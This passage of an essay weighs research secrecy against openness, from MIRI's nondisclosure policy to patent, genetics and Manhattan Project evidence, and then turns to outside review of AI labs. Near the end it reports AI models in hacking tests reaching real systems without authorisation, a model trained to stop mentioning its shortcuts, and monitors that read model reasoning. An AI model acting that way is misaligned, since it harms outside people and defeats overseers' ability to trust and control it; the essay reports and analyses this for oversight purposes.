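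The closest thing to a comparison is between people inside MIRI. In 2020, Evan Hubinger, who was exempt from the policy, wrote a survey of eleven proposals for building safe advanced AI, proposed two new versions of a safety method called debate, and mentored two newcomers who went on to publish their own work. Other researchers could read and criticise all of this, while the main project left them almost nothing to use. However, Hubinger was working on ordinary machine learning, which many outsiders already understood, and the main project was trying to replace it, so his topic might have been more productive under any policy.

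During the pandemic, many of MIRI's researchers spent 2020 living and working together in fairly rural places. They found that they got feedback sooner, ran more decisive experiments and changed direction more often. The biggest change was abandoning the main project. This fits Soares's belief that small groups away from distractions think well, but researchers can work this way and still publish what they find.

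### Secrets between colleagues

One of Soares's arguments for closed rooms was that people inside them could talk freely. In 2021 Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, described a rule that worked against this. She wrote that MIRI had told its researchers not even to ask each other what they were working on, because someone with a secret project might then have to reveal that it was secret. Instead, they were supposed to discuss their projects with an executive, who could connect people with similar projects.

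Taylor had left by the end of 2017, about a year before MIRI announced its policy, so her account describes the early private projects, and the rules may have changed later. Soares replied that she was truthfully reporting her experiences as she recalled them, but that he felt misunderstood on a few specific claims. His examples concerned a plan for using an AGI and some of Yudkowsky's tweets. He didn't dispute the rule about asking.

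Readers disagreed about whether such a rule made sense. One called it "nuts" to keep secrets inside an organisation whose staff already understood the danger. The reader argued that if you wanted these people to be ahead of everyone else, you would want them to be as productive as possible, which they couldn't be if they needed permission to talk.

Another reader answered that armies, intelligence agencies and computer security teams all withhold information from people who don't need it, even people they trust. A trustworthy person still has a small chance of slipping up, and does less damage if they know less. The reader thought an organisation should ask its staff not to share things that colleagues don't need for their work, with limited exceptions where useful. The critic accepted that they hadn't thought carefully about how to design an organisation.

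Another argument for internal secrecy was that it makes hiring easier. It is hard to hire only people whom every colleague would trust with everything, but an organisation that limits what engineers see can hire them on the word of one researcher who will work with them. The reader who made this argument still thought openness among colleagues was probably better on balance. Someone else suggested that an organisation needs its secrecy rules in place early, because it may be too late to introduce them once it knows it has a dangerous secret.

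The defence of need-to-know rules is sound in general, but it fits MIRI's situation less well. An army usually knows which facts are secret and who needs them. MIRI was looking for ideas nobody had yet, so neither a researcher nor an executive could tell in advance whose half-formed thought would help with someone else's problem. Twelve researchers on separate projects make 66 possible pairs, and the executive has to notice which pairs ought to talk. Such a rule also removes one benefit Soares claimed for the 2018 policy, that researchers could talk to colleagues first and check for danger afterwards.

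Other former staff made similar complaints. In *Thomas Kwa’s MIRI research experience* (2023), a discussion on LessWrong, an interviewer compared what past employees had told him to the compartmentalization of the Manhattan Project. He imagined how tricky it would be to build a component without knowing its purpose. Kwa had heard similar accounts but said his own team's situation was different.

### Kwa's estimate

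Kwa was on a small team that worked with MIRI from September 2022 to September 2023, after the main project had ended. Soares mentored the team loosely, spending about four hours a day with it one week in every six. The team first studied the "sharp left turn", the idea that an AI system's abilities may carry over to new situations better than its alignment does. It later tried to understand the basic structure of goal-directed thinking.

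The team worked in what Kwa called an info bubble. As he understood it, members could share their own ideas freely but needed Soares's approval to share his. Since the purpose of the project was to learn how Soares thought, nearly every idea was partly his. Before telling an outsider anything, members would have had to work out which insights it drew on and where those came from, so they had a strong incentive to share nothing. Soares also kept most of his detailed models from the team, because he thought the models were close to insights that could make AI more capable, and he rated the team's chance of success too low to justify the risk.

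The fear was that Soares's way of thinking would spread from the team to other alignment researchers, and from them to OpenAI, where it would speed up AI development. When a reader called this an extraordinary thing to believe, Kwa answered with some figures, all of which he described as very rough. He gave a 15% chance that the ideas would help with capabilities at all. If they did, he thought there was a 15% chance of their spreading if the team was careful, and 50% if its members talked to lots of people without publishing. The chance of harm is then

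0.15 × 0.15 ≈ 2% with care, and 0.15 × 0.50 = 7.5% without it,

so secrecy lowered the risk by about five percentage points. Kwa had earlier been more confident in some of the methods and would have put the chance that they were useful at 45%, which makes secrecy worth three times as much.

| Chance that the ideas help capabilities | Risk if careful | Risk if shared widely | Reduction from secrecy |
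|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 2.25% | 7.5% | 5.25 points |
| 45% | 6.75% | 22.5% | 15.75 points |

Whether that is worth having depends on what the team lost by keeping quiet. Sharing is the better choice if its benefits exceed about a nineteenth of the harm that a spread would do, using the lower figure, or about a sixth, using the higher one. Kwa didn't estimate the benefits or the harm, but he concluded that the team hadn't had enough evidence for its fear and should have shared more.

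He had the benefit of hindsight. A year without impressive results is a good reason to think your ideas aren't dangerous, but the team had to choose its rules before that year began. Kwa's suggestion for next time partly answers this objection. He thought a breakthrough was unlikely to come all at once, so a team could work publicly until it started to get impressive results, and then work in secret. This is the opposite of the advice to have secrecy rules ready early. Which is better depends on whether people can recognise the first dangerous result, and Soares had argued in 2018 that they often can't.

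The most concrete harm Kwa attributed to secrecy was that criticism came late. When the team eventually talked to Buck Shlegeris, an alignment researcher who had worked at MIRI, Shlegeris pointed out enough problems that Kwa would have left the project sooner if he had heard them earlier. The main problem was that the team's ideas were too similar to those of other computer scientists for many easy discoveries to be left. Kwa had also hoped that Soares understood some ways alignment could fail that everybody else was neglecting, but it turned out that Paul Christiano's organisation, the Alignment Research Center, was already thinking about them.

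The team didn't need to consult many people to get this kind of criticism. If telling one trusted reviewer had raised the chance of a spread by, say, two percentage points, the total risk would have risen by only 0.3 points on Kwa's lower figure. Most of the risk in his estimate comes from wide sharing, but one good critic may provide much of the benefit.

Soares replied that Kwa had overstated his view. He thought he might have ideas that could speed up AI if he put his mind to it, but he wasn't confident that any particular idea worked, and most ideas don't. He also said that the team members owed confidentiality to Vivek Hebbar, the colleague he had made the agreement with, and to Hebbar's judgement, not to Soares himself. He had tried to tell the whole team this but accepted that the message might not have got through.

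If Soares is right about the agreement, some of the team followed a stricter rule than the one he had made. This is understandable, since silence is the safe choice for someone who isn't sure whether they may repeat an idea. In that case, unclear rules caused part of the harm, and an organisation could clarify its rules without becoming more open.

Kwa's colleague Jeremy Gillen didn't share his view. He found the information rules basically reasonable and said he had learned more in six months than in any other part of his life. But he agreed that the project had failed to solve any part of alignment, and thought communication problems had slowed it by a factor of about two. Kwa also blamed inexperience and a lack of concrete problems to work on. Because there were other causes, nobody can say how much secrecy contributed to the failure.

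### What donors could see

The donor who stopped giving to MIRI in 2018 had anticipated the difficulty in a December 2017 review of the field. The donor wrote that MIRI seemed to be doing a lot of good work but had become significantly harder for outsiders to judge. When asked for its main achievements that year, MIRI had pointed to posts on a specialist research forum, which the donor regarded as work in progress. The donor still made a significant donation, but warned that MIRI might go on to produce valuable research that fewer and fewer outsiders could assess.

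A year later, after the announcement, the donor gave nothing, citing MIRI's decision in 2010 not to publish something for similar reasons. As far as the donor knew, MIRI had never released it and had perhaps forgotten about it. The donor again declined to give in 2019, remarking that talented, reclusive teams have often spent years on pointless work. The donor also gave little weight to MIRI's admission that progress had been slow that year, since organisations differ more in how they present themselves than in how well they are doing.

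When MIRI abandoned the main project, the donor's opinion of MIRI barely changed, because they had never given it much credit for research they couldn't see. This treats secret work consistently, but it means the donor would have valued a brilliant secret project about as much as a useless one.

A researcher whom MIRI funded suggested that donors could judge an organisation by the public results it produces for the money and treat its private work like administrative overhead, which isn't wasteful in itself. That is reasonable when the private part is small. But private research was MIRI's largest focus, so judging MIRI by its public results alone meant ignoring most of what it was trying to do.

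Secrecy didn't leave MIRI short of money, however. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, had awarded it $3.75 million over three years, largely because one reviewer was impressed by logical induction. So MIRI began its private phase with much of its funding won by a published result. Open Philanthropy's grants came to $1.4 million in 2018, or about 27% of what MIRI raised that year. By December 2020 it had provided $4.38 million of the roughly $6.4 million MIRI had received that year, or about 69%.

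Secrecy could plausibly have this effect, because a large funder can ask to talk to the staff and perhaps see private work, while small donors have to rely on what is public or on someone else's word. But MIRI didn't mention whether Open Philanthropy had seen the research, and other factors also affected its fundraising. The number of donors had already fallen by 16% in 2018, mostly before the announcement, after a boom in cryptocurrency prices had brought in unusually large gifts in 2017. By the end of 2021, large cryptocurrency donations had left MIRI with about $30 million, enough for roughly five years.

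### From private research to public persuasion

After 2020 MIRI spent two years looking for a better plan. Its leaders published long discussions with other researchers about why they thought the situation was so bad. But in late 2021 Yudkowsky still wanted a secret team of about five good machine-learning researchers to try out ideas, most of which he expected to fail.

In 2023 MIRI made policy and public communication a higher priority than research. It now wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people until researchers understood such systems far better. If governments weren't ready for that, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to shut down a dangerous project or stop the whole field later.

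MIRI gave two main reasons for the change. It had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and the public had taken its warnings more seriously than it expected. That March, Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* calling for a worldwide moratorium on large training runs was the magazine's most visited page for a week. Later that year, MIRI's chief executive attended a forum at the US Senate, where Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened by asking the participants how likely they thought AI was to lead to doomsday.

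Neither reason concerned the publication policy, so the change doesn't show that MIRI thought secrecy was a mistake. It does reverse a judgement behind the policy, because in 2018 MIRI no longer thought persuasion was its main strength. One staff member disagreed with the new priorities and argued that research was still MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term. They thought MIRI could contribute more through technical arguments aimed at government advisers and the heads of AI laboratories.

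MIRI's new plan also needs much less secrecy, because an enforced halt would leave no lead to protect. MIRI can't bring about a halt by itself, and the governments it needs to convince will want to see its reasons.

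## What secrecy does to the speed of research

Nobody can rerun MIRI's research under a different publication rule, so better evidence on whether secrecy speeds up research has to come from elsewhere. Most of it concerns patents, genes, laboratory mice and a few famous secret projects.

People at MIRI described drawbacks of secrecy that would apply to most closed projects. Such projects get fewer outside ideas and corrections, hiring is harder, and colleagues can't help with problems they never hear about. At first, outsiders do most of the duplicated work, because they repeat what the closed project has hidden while it can still read what they publish. Once its rivals close too, the project also has to repeat their work.

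Secrecy also saves time, which was part of Soares's case for it. A researcher who stops spending a fifth of the week on papers and talks gains 25% more time for research, but loses whatever they would have learned from the writing. Secrecy can also lengthen the project's lead by keeping its ideas from rivals, though this doesn't make the project itself any faster.

### Two speeds

A project's lead depends on how fast it and its rivals work. Suppose that with open publication a careful project would need 24 months to finish and a careless rival would need 30. The table shows how the six-month lead would change if secrecy changed their speeds.

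| Project's speed | Rival's speed | Project finishes | Rival finishes | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Month 24 | Month 30 | 6 months |
| 10% slower | 20% slower | Month 26.7 | Month 37.5 | 10.8 months |
| 10% slower | 5% slower | Month 26.7 | Month 31.6 | 4.9 months |
| 30% slower | 20% slower | Month 34.3 | Month 37.5 | 3.2 months |
| 10% faster | Unchanged | Month 21.8 | Month 30 | 8.2 months |

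Secrecy can slow a project down and still increase its lead over a rival. If the project becomes 10% slower, its lead grows as long as the rival becomes more than about 8% slower. A leading laboratory might slow its rivals that much. A small institute that supplies only a few of the ideas its rivals use probably couldn't, so its case for secrecy depends much more on whether secrecy helps its own researchers.

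### The weapon of openness

Arthur Kantrowitz, an engineering professor at Dartmouth College, thought secrecy was a losing strategy in any long contest. In *The Weapon of Openness* (1989), he argued that an open society gains more from publishing its military research in peacetime than its enemies gain from reading it. He made exceptions for secrets such as the positions of submarines.

Kantrowitz's argument is mainly about correcting errors. Some errors embarrass nobody important, and a secret project can fix those. Others are "cherished", meaning that powerful people want to keep them for money, prestige or politics. In open science, critics attack cherished errors at meetings and in journals. In a secret project, the dispute becomes a political fight in technical language, which the stronger side usually wins. Secrecy hinders new ideas in a similar way, because an inventor usually has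 to win support outside the hierarchy before anyone inside will listen. Kantrowitz thought these effects mattered most for large advances, since small ones can be made mostly through good planning.

He also expected the damage to grow as people gradually learned to use secrecy to hide waste and failure, and others picked up the habit. That takes time, so a new organisation that recruits from an open culture during an emergency can work well in secret for a while. This is how he explained the secret successes of the Second World War.

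Kantrowitz admitted that researchers like him are biased towards openness, because they earn their rewards by publishing. He also offered very little evidence, as a sympathetic reviewer on an online forum complained. The reviewer wondered why private companies, which develop many products in secret, don't decay as Kantrowitz predicted. One possible answer is that customers test a company's product once it goes on sale. A project that sells nothing until it has built an AGI would have no such test.

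One reader of the review doubted that the damage from secrecy grows over time. The NSA and the big defence contractors had worked in secret for decades, and the reader saw no sign that they were dramatically worse in the 1980s than in the 1950s. The reviewer agreed that this was probably the key uncertainty. If the damage stays constant, an organisation can sensibly remain secretive for as long as the benefits are larger, but if it grows, secrecy is only good for emergencies. Comparing decades can't settle the question, because budgets and technology changed too. The answer matters a good deal for AI, where the period of secrecy could be short or long. In his memo, Yudkowsky worried most about a final year or so in which any leak would be fatal. A year may be too short for the kind of decay Kantrowitz described, but that argument doesn't apply to an institute that stays closed for a decade.

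The same reader proposed choosing the audience for each result so that it helps good actors more than bad ones. Often this means publishing openly, because there are no bad actors, or they can't use the result, or they already know it. Otherwise it means telling people who will use it well. In computer security, for example, whoever finds a flaw customarily tells the software's maker first and the public later. The reader acknowledged that defenders who withhold their discoveries this way can't learn from each other, while attackers may be trading tips freely.

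### Patents under secrecy orders

During the Second World War, the US Patent Office ordered that about 11,200 patent applications be kept secret, including applications on radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. Inventors couldn't appeal, and anyone who disclosed an invention risked two years in prison. On 30 November 1945 the government lifted nearly all the remaining orders at once. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) used this simultaneous release to compare inventions that had been secret for years with those that had been secret for months.

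Officials had picked out the more important inventions for secrecy, so Gross compared secret patents with others of the same type and filing year, and checked whether the gap depended on how long the secrecy had lasted. It did for firms without war research contracts. Their secret patents from 1945, which had been secret for less time, were nearly 15% more likely to receive a later citation than those from 1940. The difference showed up mainly in patents that other inventors filed three or four years afterwards, and then it faded. A generation of follow-on inventions seems to be missing, but the original inventions were not permanently forgotten.

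Gross found no detectable effect for firms with war research contracts. Those firms could ask permission to show a secret invention to reliable people, especially military suppliers. This partly supports selective disclosure, although the contractors also had a government customer, which may have mattered more.

Firms that received secrecy orders at a high rate were also less likely to patent in the same field after the war, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest among small firms and those without war contracts. But a secrecy order took away a firm's patent rights and often its sales, so we can learn little from this finding about a project that chooses secrecy and can still use what it invents.

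The missing follow-on inventions are more relevant to AI. A patent office would consider them a loss, but for a project trying to protect its lead, reducing follow-on work by outsiders may be the main purpose of secrecy. The orders did keep ideas hidden. New technical words from the titles of secret patents became much more common in books and other patents only after the orders ended. Gross pointed out that under such a policy a firm and its rivals lose information about each other, which may suit whoever is already ahead.

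### Genes and mice

Two other studies cover milder restrictions. In 2001 the company Celera released a draft of the human genome that included 1,682 genes the public Human Genome Project hadn't yet sequenced. Anyone could look at Celera's data, and academics could use it for non-commercial research, but a firm that wanted to develop a product had to negotiate a licence. Celera's control over each gene ended when the public project sequenced it, in 2002 or 2003.

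Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, found that Celera's genes had an average of 1.2 scientific publications between 2001 and 2009, against 2.1 for other genes sequenced in 2001. About 3% of Celera's genes were used in a diagnostic test by 2009, against 5.4% of the others. Part of this gap arose because the public project had first targeted genes with known medical value. Williams therefore compared Celera's genes with each other, since 1,047 became free to use in 2002 and 635 a year later, and earlier research on a gene didn't predict which group it would fall into. Yearly publications on the two groups soon converged. At the end of the study, however, scientists still knew less about the functions of the genes released later, which suggests that the research lost during the extra year of restrictions was never made up. Across her methods, Williams estimated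 that the restrictions reduced research and products by roughly 20 to 30%.

That 20 to 30% does not belong in the table above as the slowdown of a rival. A scientist put off by Celera's terms could work on a different gene, so the field as a whole may have slowed much less. Celera may even have sped the field up, because the public project moved its finishing date from 2005 to 2003 after Celera entered the race. The study does show how much avoiding a short delay can be worth, since drug companies paid Celera between $5 million and $15 million a year for data they knew would be free within about two years.

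The mouse study looks at what happens when restrictions end. DuPont controlled patents on Cre-lox and Onco, two techniques for engineering laboratory mice. According to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016), academics at first needed costly licences and had to report their progress to the company every year. After agreements with the US National Institutes of Health in 1998 and 1999, they only had to fill in a one-page form and pay a small fee.

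In *Of Mice and Academics*, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2009) tracked citations to the papers that introduced 2,171 strains of mice. They compared 130 strains covered by agreements that opened access to the mice with the rest. Citations to the papers on those 130 strains rose by 30% relative to the others, and the effect grew from 22% in the first three years to 43% later on. Most of the growth came from newcomers. Citations by senior scientists who hadn't cited a paper before rose by 38%, while citations by those who had rose by 13%, an increase that could be due to chance. The new work also covered more varied topics. In the published version, Aghion, Murray and colleagues (2016) also found that openness didn't reduce the creation of new engineered mice.

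A project that practices selective disclosure, sharing its results only with people it already trusts, can keep most of its existing collaborators. But it can't invite newcomers it has never heard of, and in the mouse study those were the people who took the research in new directions. The comparison isn't exact, because the papers describing the mice were public all along and only the mice were hard to get.

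All three studies mainly measure what happened to other people's research. They can help estimate how much a closed project would slow its rivals and everybody else, including people working on safety. They provide almost no evidence on how fast the closed project itself would work, so for that we have to rely on individual cases.

### Compartments at Los Alamos

Scientists at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico designed the first atomic bombs behind a fence and under military guard. The dispute there was about how much they could tell each other. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted each worker to know the absolute minimum, according to the Nuclear Museum. Goldberg (1995) pointed out in *Groves and the Scientists* that Groves regarded the scientists' work as crucial but as only one of many critical parts of the project. Much of the rest was building and running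 factories, where people can often do their jobs well without knowing what the work is for.

Research is harder to divide in this way. The physicist Edward Condon resigned from Los Alamos on 26 April 1943 because he believed the rules would cut the laboratory off from parts of the project it needed to work with. *Here's your damned organization chart*, an account of the laboratory's organisation, quotes him warning the director, Robert Oppenheimer, that Oppenheimer was attempting an extremely difficult job "with three hands tied behind your back."

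Oppenheimer got some of the freedom that Condon wanted. According to an online history by OSTI, the US Department of Energy's scientific information office, the laboratory started a colloquium that soon became weekly and helped hold the place together. Groves complained that people there talked too much about the project as a whole, and Oppenheimer answered that it was good for morale. They agreed that scientists could attend but technicians couldn't. In a 1965 interview published by the Nuclear Museum, the physicist John Manley recalled general meetings of about 400 people, where people could learn what was going on and raise ideas, while smaller groups decided policy. Groves still banned discussion of production schedules and of engineering details at other sites, although Los Alamos badly needed this information.

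The scientists at Los Alamos produced working bombs in less than three years, which shows that a laboratory can be closed to the world, fairly open inside, and very fast. It doesn't show that secrecy made the work fast, because the laboratory also had a huge budget, extraordinary staff and the urgency of a war. The case closely fits Kantrowitz's exception for emergencies, since most of the scientists had come straight from universities. It also shows the risk of openness inside a closed group, because Klaus Fuchs, a physicist there, was passing what he learned to the Soviet Union.

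Withholding ideas from rivals can also backfire. American physicists stopped publishing on nuclear fission in 1940. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that the papers had stopped, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin urging him to build a bomb.

### The code that mathematicians found twice

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. Public-key cryptography removes this requirement. Anyone can lock a message with a key that the recipient has made public, but only the recipient has the private key that unlocks it. James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, argued in 1970 that this was possible but couldn't find a practical way to do it. Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician who had recently joined GCHQ, found one in 1973. The agency kept the work secret until 1997.

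Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography in 1976. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found a practical method in 1977 that was essentially the same as Clifford Cocks's.

Kantrowitz used cryptography as an example in 1989, before any of GCHQ's work was public. A former director of the NSA had objected to open research on codes because it might reveal weaknesses to other countries and help them make codes that the NSA couldn't break. Kantrowitz replied that if a few mathematicians working in the open could find things that other countries' secret agencies would miss, the NSA might be missing them too. But in the most important case, public-key cryptography, GCHQ had made the discovery in secret before open researchers did.

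Other parts of the story support him better. GCHQ took more than three years to get from Ellis's idea to a practical method, which came from a newcomer, Cocks. Open researchers found one about a year after Diffie and Hellman published what to look for. This is only one comparison, and luck could explain it, but it is what you would expect if the difficulty lay in getting the problem to the right person. GCHQ also made little practical use of its discovery at the time, whereas open researchers and companies built the technique into web browsers and online shopping. Secrecy kept the idea from others for about four years after Cocks's discovery.

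### Alignment research that also helps to build AI

The hardest publishing decisions for alignment researchers concern results that would help with both safety and building stronger AI. Suppose that, at current speeds, solving alignment will take 12 more years and building AGI will take 10, so AGI arrives two years too early. A paper that saves a year of alignment work and three months of AGI work narrows the gap to 15 months. A paper with those savings reversed widens it to 33 months. Publishing the first paper is worthwhile even though it brings AGI closer. But as Soares warned, nobody can reliably tell in advance which kind of result they have, and people often disagree even afterwards.

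Learning from human feedback is the best-known example. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the first model is then trained to give answers that the second rates highly. Paul Christiano and others published an influential version in 2017, partly as a step towards alignment. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained with this method to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Later that year OpenAI released ChatGPT, which was trained with the same method and set off a commercial race.

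Critics concluded that safety researchers had given the industry a better product and brought AGI closer. Christiano argued in 2023 that the effect on the pace of progress was small. He said that training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well, and that withholding the method would have hidden what models could already do and led to a more sudden jump later. He was defending his own work, but his point about substitutes is strong. If companies would have found something similar within a few months, publication brought AGI closer by a few months at most. It also gave the method to careful and careless developers alike, so it probably shortened everyone's schedule more than it changed who was ahead.

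Interpretability, the study of what a neural network is computing, raises the same worry. In 2022 Anthropic researchers described "induction heads", parts of a language model that find an earlier appearance of the current word and predict that the word that followed it will come next again. Stanford researchers soon used tests based on this finding to design a new type of language model that could compete with the standard one. So research into how models work can help people build better ones, though nobody has measured how much the finding helped in this case.

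Soares supported interpretability research but argued in 2023 that researchers should stop sharing it openly if it began to succeed. Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, two alignment researchers, preferred to judge each result separately. They suggested publishing work with little potential to improve AI systems and showing riskier work first to a few trusted people and organisations. Like other selective disclosure, relying on a trusted circle leaves out newcomers, but it preserves the chance of early criticism, which Thomas Kwa thought his closed team at MIRI had missed most.

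By 2025 companies had commercial reasons to pursue interpretability research themselves. That April Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, urged the field to work faster on it because he feared that AI would become very powerful before anyone understood it. He also said that Anthropic would try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage, and told competitors who disliked this to invest more in it. If companies do invest more, they will find more of the ideas on their own, so academics who don't publish will keep less from them.

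Work from 2026 shows how much the answer varies between results. Apollo Research's method for measuring which training pressures make a trait spread could help developers prevent cheating, but it could presumably also help them train useful skills faster. Google's account of the training run that taught a model to stop mentioning its shortcuts is much easier to judge. Developers can use it to avoid a mistake, but it hardly helps them build a stronger model. If Google had kept it secret, other laboratories would have been more likely to make the same mistake and less likely to notice. A careful project has no reason to want that to happen, even to its most careless rival.

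## What secrecy does to outside scrutiny

Other laboratories could learn from Google's mistake because Google published it. A closed project decides which of its mistakes outsiders hear about. This conflicts with practice in computer security, the field Yudkowsky took his advice from, where people rely on strangers trying to break their designs. Coral tells programmers to have a professional check their reasoning, and admires OpenBSD, whose code anyone can read. In 2007, OpenBSD's developers judged that a bug could only crash a machine, and an outside company proved them wrong.

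### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs set out rules for military codes. One was that a code should stay secure even if the enemy gets hold of the whole system, as long as they don't have the key, the short secret that unlocks the messages. Cryptographers call this Kerckhoffs's principle. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, later restated it as the assumption that the enemy knows the system.

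The principle is practical, since users can replace a leaked key in minutes but may need years to replace a leaked design. A design is likely to leak eventually because it is built into every machine and known to every engineer who worked on it. Coral's hashed passwords follow the principle because the hash function can be public.

Depending on a hidden design is called "security by obscurity". In *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) ask what AI developers can learn from the long fight against it. They concede that hiding a design makes an attack harder, since the attacker first has to work out how the system works, but argue that people who depend on hiding feel safer than they are. Flaws exist whether or not anyone has published them, and a hidden system also misses the repairs that outsiders' attacks would have prompted.

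Kerckhoffs's principle is a rule for designing a system and doesn't require anyone to publish it. A closed laboratory could build monitors that work even against a model that has read their source code, and tell nobody. But outsiders would have to take the laboratory's word that the monitors work. People trust a good cipher largely because many capable attackers who knew exactly how it worked have failed to break it.

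Suppose a design has a serious flaw, and each competent reviewer has an independent 20% chance of noticing it. The chance that at least one of *n* reviewers does so is

1 − 0.8ⁿ

which is 49% for three insiders and 99.9% for thirty outsiders. This flatters the outsiders a little, because people with the same training tend to miss the same things. It also assumes that they look. Hall and colleagues cite Schneier's warning that open code becomes safer only if people actually study it and the developers fix what they find.

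Yudkowsky's closed project keeps secrets to protect its lead, and he would want its AI to be safe even if the whole world knew the design. It therefore doesn't rely on security by obscurity in the strict sense, but it would still lose the scrutiny of the thirty outsiders.

A few things in AI do work like keys. A developer can publish how a test works, hide the questions, and write new ones if they leak. It can describe its monitoring in full and keep secret only the random choice of which actions a person will check. Model weights are different because replacing them after a theft doesn't stop the thief from using the stolen copy.

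### Which flaws are worth publishing

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) thought AI researchers were adopting the norms of computer security too readily. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, they asked whether publishing a piece of knowledge helps attackers or defenders more.

Attackers benefit from publication only if they couldn't have found the knowledge themselves and can use it. Publication therefore most helps attackers of middling ability, a range that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Defenders benefit if a remedy exists and they can spread it. Disclosing software flaws tends to help defenders because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it.

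Flaws in physical locks are hard to fix once they are published. In 2003 a researcher with a background in computer security published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which would have meant changing locks by hand all over the world.

Shevlane and Dafoe thought much AI misuse was closer to the locks. Criminals had, for example, used generated speech to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, exploiting a habit nobody can patch, that of recognising people by their voices. Automatic detectors are of limited help, partly because an attacker can use one to filter out whatever it would catch. The team behind Grover, a model that writes fake news, found that articles which had passed its detector were harder to detect afterwards. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively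 concluded that publication would, on balance, harm security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in software.

They also rejected the common excuse for publishing that another group will soon publish the same thing, since every group can say this. They wanted researchers to ask instead how they would like the whole field to decide. Yudkowsky had complained about the same excuse in projects with weak closure.

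But Shevlane and Dafoe's argument is mainly about people who misuse AI on purpose. Alignment failures are closer to accidents, and an appendix to their paper notes that the remedy for a defective technology is often to fix the technology itself. Any laboratory that reads about Google's accidental penalty can leave it out of its next training run, without having to change how the public uses telephones. So the case for publishing alignment flaws is closer to the case for publishing software flaws, at least when somebody knows a remedy. When nobody does, publication only warns people, and the value of the warning depends on whether developers will stop because of it.

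### What a reviewer needs to see

A project has several kinds of secret, and reviewers don't need all of them.

| Material | Who gains if it stays secret | What a reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The developer, and everyone a thief might harm | To run the model, sometimes without its safeguards or with a view of its internals, but not to own a copy |
| Methods for making models more capable | The developer, and anyone who wants rivals to progress slowly | Enough to judge how fast progress is and what training may have done to the model |
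| Safety methods | Chiefly a developer whose methods are weak, or one that wants to sell them | Enough detail to repeat the method elsewhere |
| Test results | A developer with bad results, or one hiding how far ahead it is | Raw results, including failed attempts and the conditions of the test |
| Incident reports | The developer's reputation and, briefly, victims who are still exposed | Complete logs, and the freedom to look for incidents the developer missed |

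Outsiders can learn a lot about a model by running it. AISI, the British testing institute, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 an exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. AISI published this on 4 August, and Anthropic's assessment followed in October.

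Capability methods are harder to separate from safety. A reviewer doesn't need to know how to get a better score, but some details of training change how much anyone should trust the finished model. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, highlights Anthropic's disclosures that it had exposed its models' reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot" and had trained directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run. A reviewer who didn't know about the grading pressure would put too much trust in monitors that read the reasoning. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing these facts.

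Safety methods are the easiest case for publication, as Bostrom thought in 2016. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the evaluation group METR, adds a practical reason in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She writes that companies mostly learn about each other's safety work from public documents, because sharing details privately with a competitor is socially and legally difficult. Researchers at AI companies read their rivals' risk reports for this purpose, but the reports usually leave out the details needed to copy a method.

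A true summary of test results can still leave out important information. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in its public August report that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. In the private report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. "Less than two" would also describe a speed-up of 1.2, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

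Developers have more reason to hide incidents than any other material, and incidents are also the easiest to overlook. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cases, found by searching about 141,000 transcripts, in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking tests. The testers had told the model it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August, staff gathering transcripts to show METR came across a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic found the fourth incident itself, but it might not have done so in August if it hadn't had to prepare for METR.

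Developers also choose how to describe an incident. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a critic's complaint that Anthropic had told Congress these events were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. The company later backed away from that description, and Dario Amodei agreed that it could have handled the matter better. Someone with the full transcripts could have challenged the first description immediately.

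### METR inside Anthropic

METR's work on Anthropic is the most thorough attempt so far to review a closed laboratory. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August with redactions, resembles the written safety-story that Coral asked for. In its section on misalignment, the company argues from eight claims that the risk of catastrophe is low. Two of these are that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and that severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed.

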